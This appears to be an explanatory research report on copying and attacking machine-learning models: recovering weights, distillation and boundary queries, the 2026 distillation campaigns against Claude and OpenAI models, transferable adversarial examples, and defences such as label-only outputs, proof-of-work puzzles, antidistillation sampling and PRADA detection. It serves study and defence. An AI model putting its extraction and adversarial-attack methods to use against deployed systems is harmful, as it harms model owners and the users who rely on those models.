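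A ReLU network's weights can never be fully recovered from its outputs, because its neurons can always be reordered and rescaled without changing the output. Rolnick and Körding show that some networks also allow other changes that don't affect the output, and that these networks are not isolated exceptions.

Even so, a hidden ReLU layer usually leaves less ambiguity than a network's final representation, which exact probabilities determine only up to a linear map. The numbers in the final representation can be mixed because they feed directly into a weighted sum, whose weights can be adjusted to undo the mixing. In a hidden layer, ReLU acts on each neuron separately before the next weighted sum, so mixing the neurons' signals generally changes the network's answers. For example, if two neurons receive signals of 3 and −2, ReLU passes on 3 and 0, which add up to 3. If the signals are added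 first, ReLU receives 1 and passes on 1. Neurons that are always on are an exception, because ReLU leaves their signals unchanged.

The uniqueness results also require two networks to agree exactly. Baum and Lang's 99.7% accurate copy lacked 154 of the original's 200 neurons, so near-perfect agreement on typical inputs does not show that an attacker has recovered the weights.

### From weights to concepts

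Recovered weights show which inputs activate each neuron, but they do not fully determine the distance between two inputs in the original network's representations. Rescaling a hidden neuron's weights can change these distances without changing any answer, as can applying a linear map to the final representation.

Even the original weights would not reveal what a neuron represents. A first-layer neuron in the CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 incoming weights, one for each colour value in the image. They specify exactly when the neuron is active, but do not show whether it responds to wings, blue sky, or some mixture that has no name. Deeper neurons are even harder to interpret because their inputs are the activities of other neurons.

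Someone with the weights can run the network and record its internal activity for any image, so they can test whether a neuron responds to wings. They still have to think of the test and interpret the result. In Liu and Yang's audit, for example, access to the weights barely improved GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of the clinical networks.

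## Do answers near the boundary make a model easier to copy?

Answers near the boundary can make a model much easier to copy for someone who has no relevant inputs of their own, but they help less if the copier already has some. The companies accused of copying language models in 2026 seem to have wanted good answers to ordinary questions, not answers to ambiguous ones.

### Training a copy on a model's answers

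Most people who copy a model train a surrogate on its answers, because they don't need its exact weights. Training a surrogate can cost less than building a model from scratch, because the original's owner has already paid for the labels and the experiments.

Some simple models can be copied without any training. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML almost perfectly, in some cases by solving equations. Suppose a hospital's risk model is a logistic regression with log-odds of

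a × age + b × blood pressure + c.

The service returns a probability, which anyone can convert into log-odds. Each patient then provides one equation, and three patients are generally enough to find a, b and c. A model with 25 inputs would take 26 patients.

If the probabilities are exact, a patient at 99% provides as good an equation as one at 50%. Rounding to the nearest percent makes the borderline patient more informative, because a probability rounded to 50% means that the log-odds are between −0.02 and 0.02, while one rounded to 99% means that they are between 4.18 and 5.29, a range about 28 times as wide.

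Neural networks are much harder to solve as equations, so copiers usually train a surrogate instead. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish between a copy's accuracy and its fidelity to the original. Someone who wants an accurate copy would prefer to leave out the original's mistakes, while someone who wants a faithful copy needs them. They also argued that no copy made by training will match the original on every possible input, so they turned to recovering the weights directly.

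### What the losing categories teach

Copying by training is a form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised in 2015 as a way to compress a large model (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student). They argued that the probabilities the teacher gives to the categories it didn't choose contain much of what it has learned. A photograph of a cat might get a small probability of "dog" and a far smaller one of "truck", and the student can learn something from the difference about how cats, dogs and trucks are related.

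The effect is easy to see in the blurred photograph that a classifier called 49% cat, 44% dog and 7% rabbit. Suppose a student starts by giving each animal a third. In training with cross-entropy, the push on each of the student's logits is proportional to the target probability minus the student's current one. In percentage points, and using the unrounded probabilities (rabbit's is 6.6%), the pushes are:

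| What the student learns from | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "cat" | +67 | −33 | −33 |
| The teacher's probabilities | +16 | +11 | −27 |

The label lowers "dog" as much as "rabbit". The probabilities raise "dog", because the teacher considers it nearly as likely as "cat".

On a sharp photograph, the probabilities of the losing classes are so small that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 5, the sharp photograph's logits of 5, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.2 and 0, and the probabilities change from 98%, 2% and 1% to 55%, 25% and 20%. The student can then learn from it that this cat looks slightly more like a dog than a rabbit.

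In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to train a student on MNIST digits. After they corrected the student's general tendency to avoid answering "3", it still recognised nearly all the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

A copier with exact probabilities can apply a temperature too, so it needs ambiguous inputs less. A copier that receives only hard labels can learn which category came second only by changing an input until its label switches. Boundary queries should therefore be more useful when a service returns less information. Even if the student's answers are very similar to the teacher's, it may not share the teacher's internal representation.

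### Why boundary queries ought to save effort

The blood-test example shows the largest possible saving. Six well-chosen queries located a cut-off between 20 and 80 to within one unit. Picking values at random from that range would have taken about 120 queries on average.

Querying near the boundary saves far fewer queries for photographs, because the boundary between cats and dogs is a surface and not a single point. A copier who sees only labels could take a path from a photograph of a cat to one of a dog and repeatedly halve the section where the label changes. Ten queries would locate the change to within a thousandth of the path, but only for that path. With 1,000 queries, the copier could locate about 100 boundary points this precisely or get labels for 1,000 different photographs. If the photographs are varied, the 1,000 labels could easily be more useful.

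A more precise boundary also raises fidelity only if some of the test inputs lie between the original's boundary and the copy's.

### Evidence that the boundary helps

In 2019, Byeongho Heo and colleagues tested distillation with samples near the teacher's decision boundary. They altered training images until the teacher was close to switching its answer, then trained the student on these images as well as the originals. These students were more accurate than students trained with ordinary distillation.

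This supports the general idea, but the researchers had the teacher's training images and could use its gradients to find the nearest boundary. A copier usually has access to neither. The researchers also wanted an accurate student, so their results don't show how often the student would repeat the teacher's mistakes.

In *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024) tested a copier who knew neither the original's architecture nor its training data. Earlier methods for this situation mostly collected labels where the original was confident. Biton Dor and Mirsky instead searched for low-confidence inputs using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most promising candidates and keeps the best.

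They compared their method with four others on three image collections of increasing resolution. It needed 10 to 600 times fewer queries and produced more accurate copies. An attack that took a million queries with another method would take between about 1,700 and 100,000 with this one.

The copies' boundaries also matched the originals' better. When Biton Dor and Mirsky made adversarial examples for a copy, an average of 82% also fooled the original, compared with 60% for the earlier methods. This effect, called transfer, is a more direct test of the boundary than accuracy, because an adversarial example has to cross the boundary in both models.

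Some of the improvement may have come from the evolutionary search rather than the choice of region, since the new method differed in both from the methods it was compared with. Those methods also start without data, so the comparison doesn't show that boundary samples would work better than suitable photographs.

*Marich* (2023) uses ambiguity as one of three criteria for choosing queries from public data. It first selects the inputs about which the current copy is most uncertain, then looks for variety among them, and finally favours those on which the copy and the original differ most. Starting with uncertainty is useful partly because it is quick to calculate. Selecting 100 of 4,500 handwritten digits by uncertainty took 1.8 seconds, compared with 41.6 seconds by the difference between the two models.

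### Evidence that relevant data matters more

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran et al., 2023) argues that the copier's own data affects the result more than the method of choosing queries does. Once a copier has inputs that resemble the original model's training data, the original model mainly labels them, and those labels reveal little about its boundary.

Suppose the original model is 95% accurate and labels 1,000 photographs. About 950 of the labels are correct, so a careful person would have given the same ones. Only the other 50 reflect anything peculiar to this model. The copier avoids paying for labelling but still has to collect the photographs, which is often the expensive part.

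To estimate how hard it is to find relevant inputs without such data, Shafran and colleagues sent random queries to two classifiers. One sorted CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other judged whether one sentence in a pair from the MNLI dataset follows from the other. They counted a query as relevant if the classifier answered with high confidence. By this measure, 59% of queries to the photograph classifier and 45% of queries to the sentence classifier were relevant.

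A classifier's confidence is a rough guide to whether an input is relevant. A classifier can be confident about an input unlike anything it was trained on, and a picture halfway between a cat and a dog would fail the confidence test although it is clearly relevant. Shafran and colleagues recognised that their estimate depended on the classifier's confidence, and repeated the measurement after softening its probabilities with a temperature of 2.

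Low confidence can therefore mean that an input is a borderline case, which shows how the model separates two categories, or that it is unrelated to both. Biton Dor and Mirsky search for low confidence because of the first possibility, while Shafran and colleagues treat it as a warning sign because of the second.

The problem is particularly clear in text. *MeaeQ* (2023) presents a method for copying text classifiers that mainly uses sentences related to the classifier's task. The paper compares it with other methods, including one that sends random sentences from Wikipedia and one that chooses the sentences about which the current copy is most uncertain. With few queries, task-related sentences gave higher fidelity than either on all four datasets.

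A copy of a film-review classifier may be very uncertain about "The parish has 412 inhabitants", but the original's answer would reveal little about how it classifies reviews. The copy's uncertainty is also a poor guide to choosing inputs early on, because after only a few answers its boundary may be far from the original's. Inputs that are ambiguous for the copy may then be easy for the original.

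The *MeaeQ* comparison does not show that ambiguity is useless, because the task-related sentences differed from the others both in relevance and in how uncertain the copy was about them. A fairer test would compare the most ambiguous relevant inputs with a random selection of relevant inputs. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover's work on in-context learning came close to this, since every point on their grid was relevant, and the least certain points helped more than random ones.

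### Which copiers benefit

These results are consistent if what a copier still needs to learn depends on the data they start with. Someone with no data has to invent inputs, and most of those far from the boundary only confirm labels the copy already gives. A copier with plenty of suitable photographs will already have many near the boundary, because ordinary collections include blurred and unusual pictures.

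The purpose of the copy also matters. A copier who wants to sell an accurate service mostly needs correct labels on common inputs, while one who wants to make adversarial examples needs the copy's boundary to be right just beyond those inputs, where few natural photographs lie. This could explain why Biton Dor and Mirsky's improvement in transfer was so large, and why copiers with other goals may not see as large a gain.

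Researchers have also begun to apply the idea to systems other than classifiers. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) considers systems that estimate costs from the circumstances and return the best plan. For example, a delivery company's system might estimate journey times from the weather and return a route. Like a hard label, the route does not show how much worse the second-best route would be. The paper sets out two ways to copy such a system, one by sampling at random and the other by sampling near the boundaries where the best plan changes.

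### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Developers of language models often distil their own large models into smaller ones. In 2026 several American companies accused competitors of distilling their models without permission.

Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. It reported over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese companies:

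| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and rewording of politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the attributions, which it based on network addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. It described distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, but objected to the use of false accounts and the breach of its terms.

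OpenAI described a different campaign on 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. This campaign targeted protected reasoning, the record a model produces while working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. OpenAI said this record can contain information missing from the final answer and can help others reproduce the model's abilities. Protected reasoning is useful to a copier for much the same reason as the probabilities of losing categories, since both contain more information than the answer alone.

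According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully stopped the operation. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all of it was connected. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution.

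### How the accused companies replied

Moonshot's clearest denial came between these two accounts and concerned Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July. Some observers suspected that the company had distilled K3 from American models. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, replied that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models and that its improvement came mainly from original changes to its architecture and training (Lin Wenqi, 2026, *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*). Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, also thought that distillation could not account for its performance.

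China's government rejected the accusations more broadly. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, dated 27 July 2026, a spokesperson for the Chinese ministry said that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

The dispute widened in September, when three US agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said these companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests and that distillation was central to how they developed their models. Feng Yaren and colleagues (2026), in *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部：美方指控于事无凭，于法无据*, quote An Bo, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, as saying that the public evidence does not support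 the conclusion that distillation was central, whether or not the companies used American models' outputs. An pointed to their success in building capable models with limited computing power.

Both claims could be true. A company could collect millions of Claude's answers and still make most of its progress through its own research. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much those answers improved the company's model.

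### Useful answers instead of ambiguous inputs

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported that the copiers looked for questions the models were undecided on. Anthropic described very large numbers of similar prompts about a few valuable skills. Its example is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. The copiers wanted either good answers to train on or tasks for their own models to practise on.

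A later accusation suggests that some of them used their customers' questions instead of choosing their own. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (Lin Cheng-chih, 2026) summarises a report published on 10 September, in which Anthropic alleges that in ten days Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek, which faced a similar accusation, did not reply to a request sent outside office hours.

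A competitor who wants a capable model rather than a faithful copy of Claude has reason to ask ordinary questions. When Claude is about equally likely to give either of two answers, it may well give the wrong one, and wrong answers don't help the competitor. A program that passes its tests is good training material even if Claude was never close to writing it differently.

MiniMax's reported behaviour also fits the aim of collecting good answers. When Anthropic released a new, better model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Someone tracing the boundaries of one model would have had a reason to stay with the old version, because two versions can treat borderline cases differently.

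A copier also has less need to ration queries when the answers are text. If each token were as unpredictable as a coin toss, a 500-token answer would contain 500 bits of information, compared with at most about ten for a label from a thousand categories. The model also makes many close choices between words as it writes, so ordinary text gives a copier some evidence about ambiguous cases without having to look for them. However, the text shows only which words the model picked, not how close the alternatives were.

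The grading tasks that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are the most similar to boundary queries. Claude scored answers against a list of criteria, and the scores could serve as rewards for training another model. Scores for two answers of almost equal quality would show where Claude places the boundary between better and worse. Anthropic did not say how close the answers were in quality, and a company training its own model would also need scores for clearly good and clearly bad answers.

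## Why does knowledge of the boundary help in designing adversarial inputs?

To fool a classifier on a single photograph, an attacker only needs to know where the boundary passes closest to that photograph, because an adversarial example is an image just across it. A small change will cross the boundary only if the boundary is near and the change goes in the right direction. Copying the classifier requires learning the boundary wherever inputs are likely to fall.

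### Distance and direction

For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary has an exact formula. Suppose a classifier multiplies two numbers by the weights 3 and 4, adds the products, subtracts 5, and answers "yes" if the resulting score is positive. For the input (3, 4), the score is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 − 5 = 20. The score changes fastest in the direction of the weights, where one unit of distance changes it by √(3² + 4²) = 5. The boundary is therefore 20/5 = 4 units away, and its nearest point is (0.6, 0.8). In general, the distance from an input x is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w is the vector of weights, ‖w‖ is its length (here 5), and b is the constant (here −5).

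A step in the wrong direction can leave the score unchanged. Moving from (3, 4) to (7, 1) covers 5 units, more than the distance to the boundary, but the score is still 20.

Direction matters even more for images because they have thousands of inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If a linear classifier gives each one a weight of 1 or −1, changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 30.72. If each value is instead raised or lowered at random by the same amount, the score typically shifts by only about 0.55. Random noise therefore rarely fools a classifier that is easily fooled by a directed change of the same size.

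Deep networks have no such formula because their boundaries bend. The direction that reaches the boundary soonest from one image may be useless for another. Researchers can estimate the distance by dividing the gap between the top two logits by the rate at which that gap changes with the pixels. The estimate is reliable only if that rate stays about the same all the way to the boundary.

This estimate also shows how a clear image can be as close to the boundary as an ambiguous one. In the earlier example, the gap between the logits for "cat" and "dog" was 4 for the sharp photograph and 0.1 for the blurred one. If the gap changes 40 times as fast around the sharp photograph, the two images are equally far from the boundary.

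The distance to a boundary is easy to calculate in a network's last hidden layer, because the logits are weighted sums of that layer's activity. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) reports these distances for a CIFAR-10 classifier. For one photograph of a cat, the nearest boundary was with "bird", 2.546 units away, followed by "dog" at 2.629. But when Yousefzadeh searched for an image that would produce the activity at the nearest boundary point, the result looked very different from the photograph, so a short distance in the hidden layer can require a large change to the pixels.

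### Finding the direction from outside

Attackers can estimate the right direction in several ways without access to a network's weights. If the network returns scores, they can estimate its gradients from many queries. They can also use labels alone. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek proved that, for linear classifiers with continuous inputs, an attacker needs only a polynomial number of queries to find a nearly minimal change that alters the label, and doesn't have to reconstruct the whole classifier.

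Wieland Brendel and colleagues showed in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that labels are also enough to design adversarial inputs for deep image classifiers. Earlier label-only methods had worked only on simple models or datasets. Brendel and colleagues argued that their approach was more realistic than methods that need gradients or scores, which most deployed systems do not provide.

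Another way is to craft adversarial examples on a surrogate, whose gradients the attacker can calculate, and rely on them transferring to the hidden model. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues did this in 2017 with a surrogate trained on the hidden model's answers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) explains that an attacker can choose queries to locate the hidden model's boundary, even if they aren't realistic images. This makes the two models more likely to share adversarial examples. Biton Dor and Mirsky's results support this, since adversarial examples transferred more often from their copies made with boundary queries.

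Even models trained on different data can share adversarial examples. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, illustrates this with two logistic regressions trained on different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s. They learned similar weights, and in a linear model the weights give the direction to the boundary. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that adversarial examples also transfer between quite different kinds of model, such as neural networks and decision trees. Goodfellow adds that an attacker who trains a surrogate model only on their own data depends partly on luck.

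Fooling a second model is also easier than making it give a particular wrong label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that adversarial examples designed to produce a particular wrong label in one model almost never produced the same label in another. Many more did when the researchers designed them to fool several models at once.

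### Inferring the design of a hidden network

If adversarial examples transfer better between similar networks, knowing the hidden network's type should help in designing them. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) tested whether an outsider could identify the type and benefit from knowing it.

Researchers trained thousands of MNIST classifiers that differed in 12 ways, including the number of layers, the activation function and the part of the data used for training. They trained another model to predict these features from a classifier's probabilities for 100 images of digits. Its average accuracy on new classifiers was 73.4%, compared with 34.9% for guessing. It predicted whether a classifier used max pooling with 94.9% accuracy.

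Most of this information came from the digits that the classifiers considered less likely. Accuracy fell to 39.5% when the classifiers returned only the most likely digit, compared with 54.4% when they returned only the least likely one. Accurate classifiers mostly agree on the most likely digit, so it reveals little about how they differ.

Oh and colleagues then turned to 19 ImageNet classifiers from five families, each with its own basic design. With 100 queries, their method identified the family correctly 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also made adversarial examples using other networks and measured how often the hidden network misclassified them:

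| Family of the hidden network | Unaltered images | Examples made with a mix of families | Examples made with the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 38% | 70% | 64% |
| VGG | 32% | 93% | 96% |
| VGG with batch normalisation | 28% | 93% | 95% |
| ResNet | 30% | 75% | 87% |
| DenseNet | 29% | 80% | 90% |

Knowing the hidden network's family raised the misclassification rate for four of the five families, most clearly for ResNet and DenseNet. Across all families, the rate was 82.2% when the researchers used a mix of families, 85.7% when they used the family their method had predicted, and 86.2% when they knew the true family. With full access to the hidden network, it was 100%.

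This is the most direct evidence that inferring a model's internals helps an attacker, but the gain was only 3.5 percentage points. The test used 100 photographs, and the hidden network always came from a family with other publicly available members. Oh and colleagues inferred the network's design rather than its concepts. *BlackboxBench* (2023) later supported part of their explanation by showing that every model tested was vulnerable to adversarial examples made using models from its own family, while transfer between families varied more.

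### Real features that people do not use

Adversarial examples transfer between networks only partly because the networks have similar designs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks learn real patterns in the data that people do not notice. Different networks learn many of the same patterns, so a change that exploits these shared patterns fools more than one network.

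They distinguish useful features from robust ones. Let y be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and let f(x) be the strength of a feature in image x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each image. Suppose a faint pattern has an average strength of 0.2 in dogs and −0.2 in cats. The pattern is useful, but it is not robust if an attacker can shift it by 0.5, because its average in dogs can then fall to −0.3, which indicates "cat".

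To test whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues made slight changes to photographs so that a classifier gave them a new label, then used that label as the correct answer in training. A photograph that still looked like a dog might therefore have the label "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels:

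| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images with a fixed new label for each original category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The networks could learn to recognise cats from images that looked like dogs, so the small changes must have contained real information about cats. The result in the last row is especially striking because the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

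Ilyas and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that learned most from these images, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

### Objections to the features argument

Some of the accuracy may have come from features that people can recognise. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that the small changes also introduced faint traces of robust features. In the version with random labels, these traces could account for an accuracy of at least 23.5%, compared with the full 88%. This weakens the result but leaves most of the accuracy unexplained.

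Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection by constructing adversarial examples that do not exploit shared features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this work on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Networks trained on Nakkiran's kind of example reached only 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the same as guessing. When the researchers repeated the original experiment, the networks reached 62.0% and 33.4%.

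Crawford and colleagues conclude that some adversarial examples exploit features of the data, while others exploit "bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained network. To tell them apart, they checked whether each adversarial change also affected four networks that differed from the original only in their random starting weights. They counted the effect as small if it was less than a tenth of the usual difference between images from the two categories.

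The effect was small for 64.3% of successful adversarial examples against an ordinary network when each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its range. This share fell to 0.2% when the limit was 8/255. Bugs are therefore common among the smallest changes, while shared features dominate among larger ones. However, the measure would wrongly count a genuine feature as a bug if only one of the five networks had learned it.

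Bugs, the examples designed not to transfer, were also more fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied slight rotations, crops and similar alterations, 85.7% of bugs went back to their original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples can have other causes, so the disagreement is narrower than their paper's title suggests. The two kinds of example may also explain why a particular wrong label rarely transfers between networks. A change that fools several networks has to rely more on what they share than a change designed for one network, which can exploit that network's bugs.

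It is less certain whether the shared features are beyond human perception. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people agreed, at rates well above chance, with a machine's labels for two kinds of adversarial image. It also raises the question of whether people who could recognise these features would use them to categorise things.

### Moving the boundary away

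The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples to move the boundary further from ordinary images. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, an ordinary network classified 94.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.7% after changes of up to 8/255. An adversarially trained network scored 87.8% on the unaltered images and 61.6% on the altered ones. Its accuracy fell to 14.2% when the limit rose to 16/255, so the boundary had moved, but larger changes could still cross it.

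Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard. These were the results of the most robust model in three of its categories:

| Images | Largest change to any colour value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

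The leaderboard's attacks use a model's gradients, so an outsider without access to them would usually do less damage. Its newest models date from 2024, and better ones may exist. Bunzel also found that robust models were less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same architecture, by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points depending on the category.

A more robust boundary is not necessarily closer to the one people use. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers, drawn from a set of four, to generate 1,008 images that the two classifiers in a pair labelled differently. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because each choice matched one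 classifier in the pair and not the other, but the similar individual rates show that none of the four was clearly more human-like than the rest.

The results for 17 other robust models are better evidence, because those models were not used to make the images. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Accuracy under attack did not predict which of the 17 agreed most with people. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a model's answers only very close to ordinary photographs and gives no direct guidance about where the boundary should lie further away.

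### How adversarial and ambiguous images differ

Adversarial and ambiguous images can both lie near a boundary, but an adversarial image usually still looks clear to people.

In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) measured the distance from adversarial and ordinary images to the decision boundary in hundreds of random directions. From adversarial examples made with very small changes, most directions soon led back to the original image's category. Ordinary images were generally further from the boundary and, on MNIST, had a wider variety of neighbouring categories. Adversarial examples designed to withstand small random changes were harder to recognise, but a classifier using the distances and neighbouring categories still distinguished them from ordinary images with 90.4% accuracy.

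Unlike He and colleagues, Yousefzadeh studied ambiguous images separately. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier, Yousefzadeh measured each image's distance from the boundary and from the region covered by all possible blends of the training images.

| Image | Distance to the boundary | Distance to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 2.546 | 0.508 |
| Bird with wires above and below it | 0.3745 | 2.143 |
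| The same bird with the wires removed | 1.225 | 0.605 |
| Another test photograph | 2.494 | 0.845 |
| Adversarial version of that photograph | 0.0001 | 0.640 |

The bird was ambiguous to the classifier because the wires made the picture unlike anything in its training data. The adversarial image was extremely close to the boundary but also close to the training data. Distance to the boundary alone therefore doesn't show why an image is near the boundary.

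The contrast may be less general than these examples suggest. Yousefzadeh studied only one classifier and used the same two distances to define ambiguity, although people had also found most of the resulting images ambiguous in earlier experiments. Methods that look for the smallest change tend to stop just across the boundary, which helps explain the distance of 0.0001, but other adversarial examples could lie further across.

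### Does understanding the concepts help?

An attacker does not need to understand a model's concepts to fool it with a barely visible change. With full access, Oh and colleagues fooled the hidden networks every time by following gradients, without knowing what the altered patterns meant. A surrogate model can also learn the shared features that let attacks transfer, even if nobody can name them.

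Understanding a model's concepts may help an attacker predict which changes will work on other models. If Crawford and colleagues are right, a change that exploits a feature of the data should often transfer, while one that exploits a bug should not. But they identified the two kinds of change by comparing networks' answers, not by interpreting the features. None of these researchers compared an attacker who understood a model's concepts with one who only measured distances, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

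Knowing a classifier's concepts is more useful for predicting mistakes on images far from ordinary photographs, where the distance to the nearest boundary helps little. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on texture when cues conflict can expect it to call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant, without querying it. People would notice the skin, though, so the image would not be an adversarial example in the usual sense.

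## Can a model's owner limit or detect this kind of probing?

A model's owner can make probing slower and more expensive, but researchers have not found a way to prevent it without affecting honest users. Ambiguous inputs are part of the difficulty, because honest users also ask about borderline cases.

### Revealing less with each answer

The simplest defence is to return a label instead of scores, which hides the model's confidence and its second choice. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tested this in *PRADA* by copying classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. Withholding scores only slightly reduced how often the copies agreed with the original, but adversarial examples made using those copies fooled the original less often. Ito and colleagues also recovered the weights of small networks from labels alone.

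An owner can round the model's scores. But with two categories, rounding to the nearest percent hides much more about clear cases than about ambiguous ones, so it is a poor way to hide the decision boundary.

Noise has a similar weakness. Owners usually want the top category to stay correct, so they add noise that never changes it. *D-ADD* (2025) concludes that such noise gives almost no protection against someone who copies the model from its labels alone. To hide the boundary, the owner would have to return some wrong labels, and even that may not help much. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that randomly altered labels increase the number of queries a copier needs by only a logarithmic factor, which grows very slowly.

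Honest users lose the same information as copiers. A doctor who sees only "low risk" cannot tell a patient at 5% from one at 45%, who may need closer monitoring. Wrong labels near the boundary would most harm the patients the doctor was already unsure about.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes a defence that keeps every answer accurate but requires the user's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read each one. The puzzles get harder as the user's queries reveal more about the model. The method estimates what a query reveals with PATE, a technique in which several models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each input. The estimate is highest when the models disagree, so ambiguous inputs lead to the hardest puzzles. This directly discourages boundary queries, but a clinic that mostly asks about difficult cases would also face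 harder puzzles.

### Changing the text that a language model returns

Many language model providers now also restrict access to token probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced some models' full reasoning with summaries (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*).

Researchers have also tried to alter a teacher model's text so that a student model learns less from it. Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher choose some words that are likely to make a student perform worse. According to Libon and colleagues, it can reduce students' accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 40%, but the teacher's own accuracy falls by about 20%. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method sometimes left the final answer correct but made the reasoning incoherent or switched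 it into another language.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) tries to avoid worsening answers for honest users by linking the random choices a model makes for different accounts. Each account receives answers of normal quality, but answers pooled from many accounts are less useful for training. In tests on text and images, student models trained on the pooled answers performed worse. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the answers only when the service suspects distillation, so its effect on honest users depends on how often the service wrongly suspects them.

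These defences look stronger when researchers test them against a copier who doesn't adapt. Libon and colleagues found that most evaluations assume a copier who asks each question once and trains on the answers as they arrive. Small, realistic changes to that assumption reversed the conclusion about whether antidistillation sampling works. *DistillGuard* (2026) reached a negative conclusion about the defences it tested even without such changes, though it used only one teacher and one student, both Qwen models.

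### Comparing a user's queries with one another

Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA, which uses the distances between one user's queries to detect attempts to copy a model. If a user sends photographs of traffic signs, PRADA measures how far each photograph is from the most similar earlier one with the same label. These distances roughly follow a bell curve when the photographs are varied, but repeatedly altering earlier photographs by a fixed amount produces a spike of almost identical distances. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances depart too far from a bell curve.

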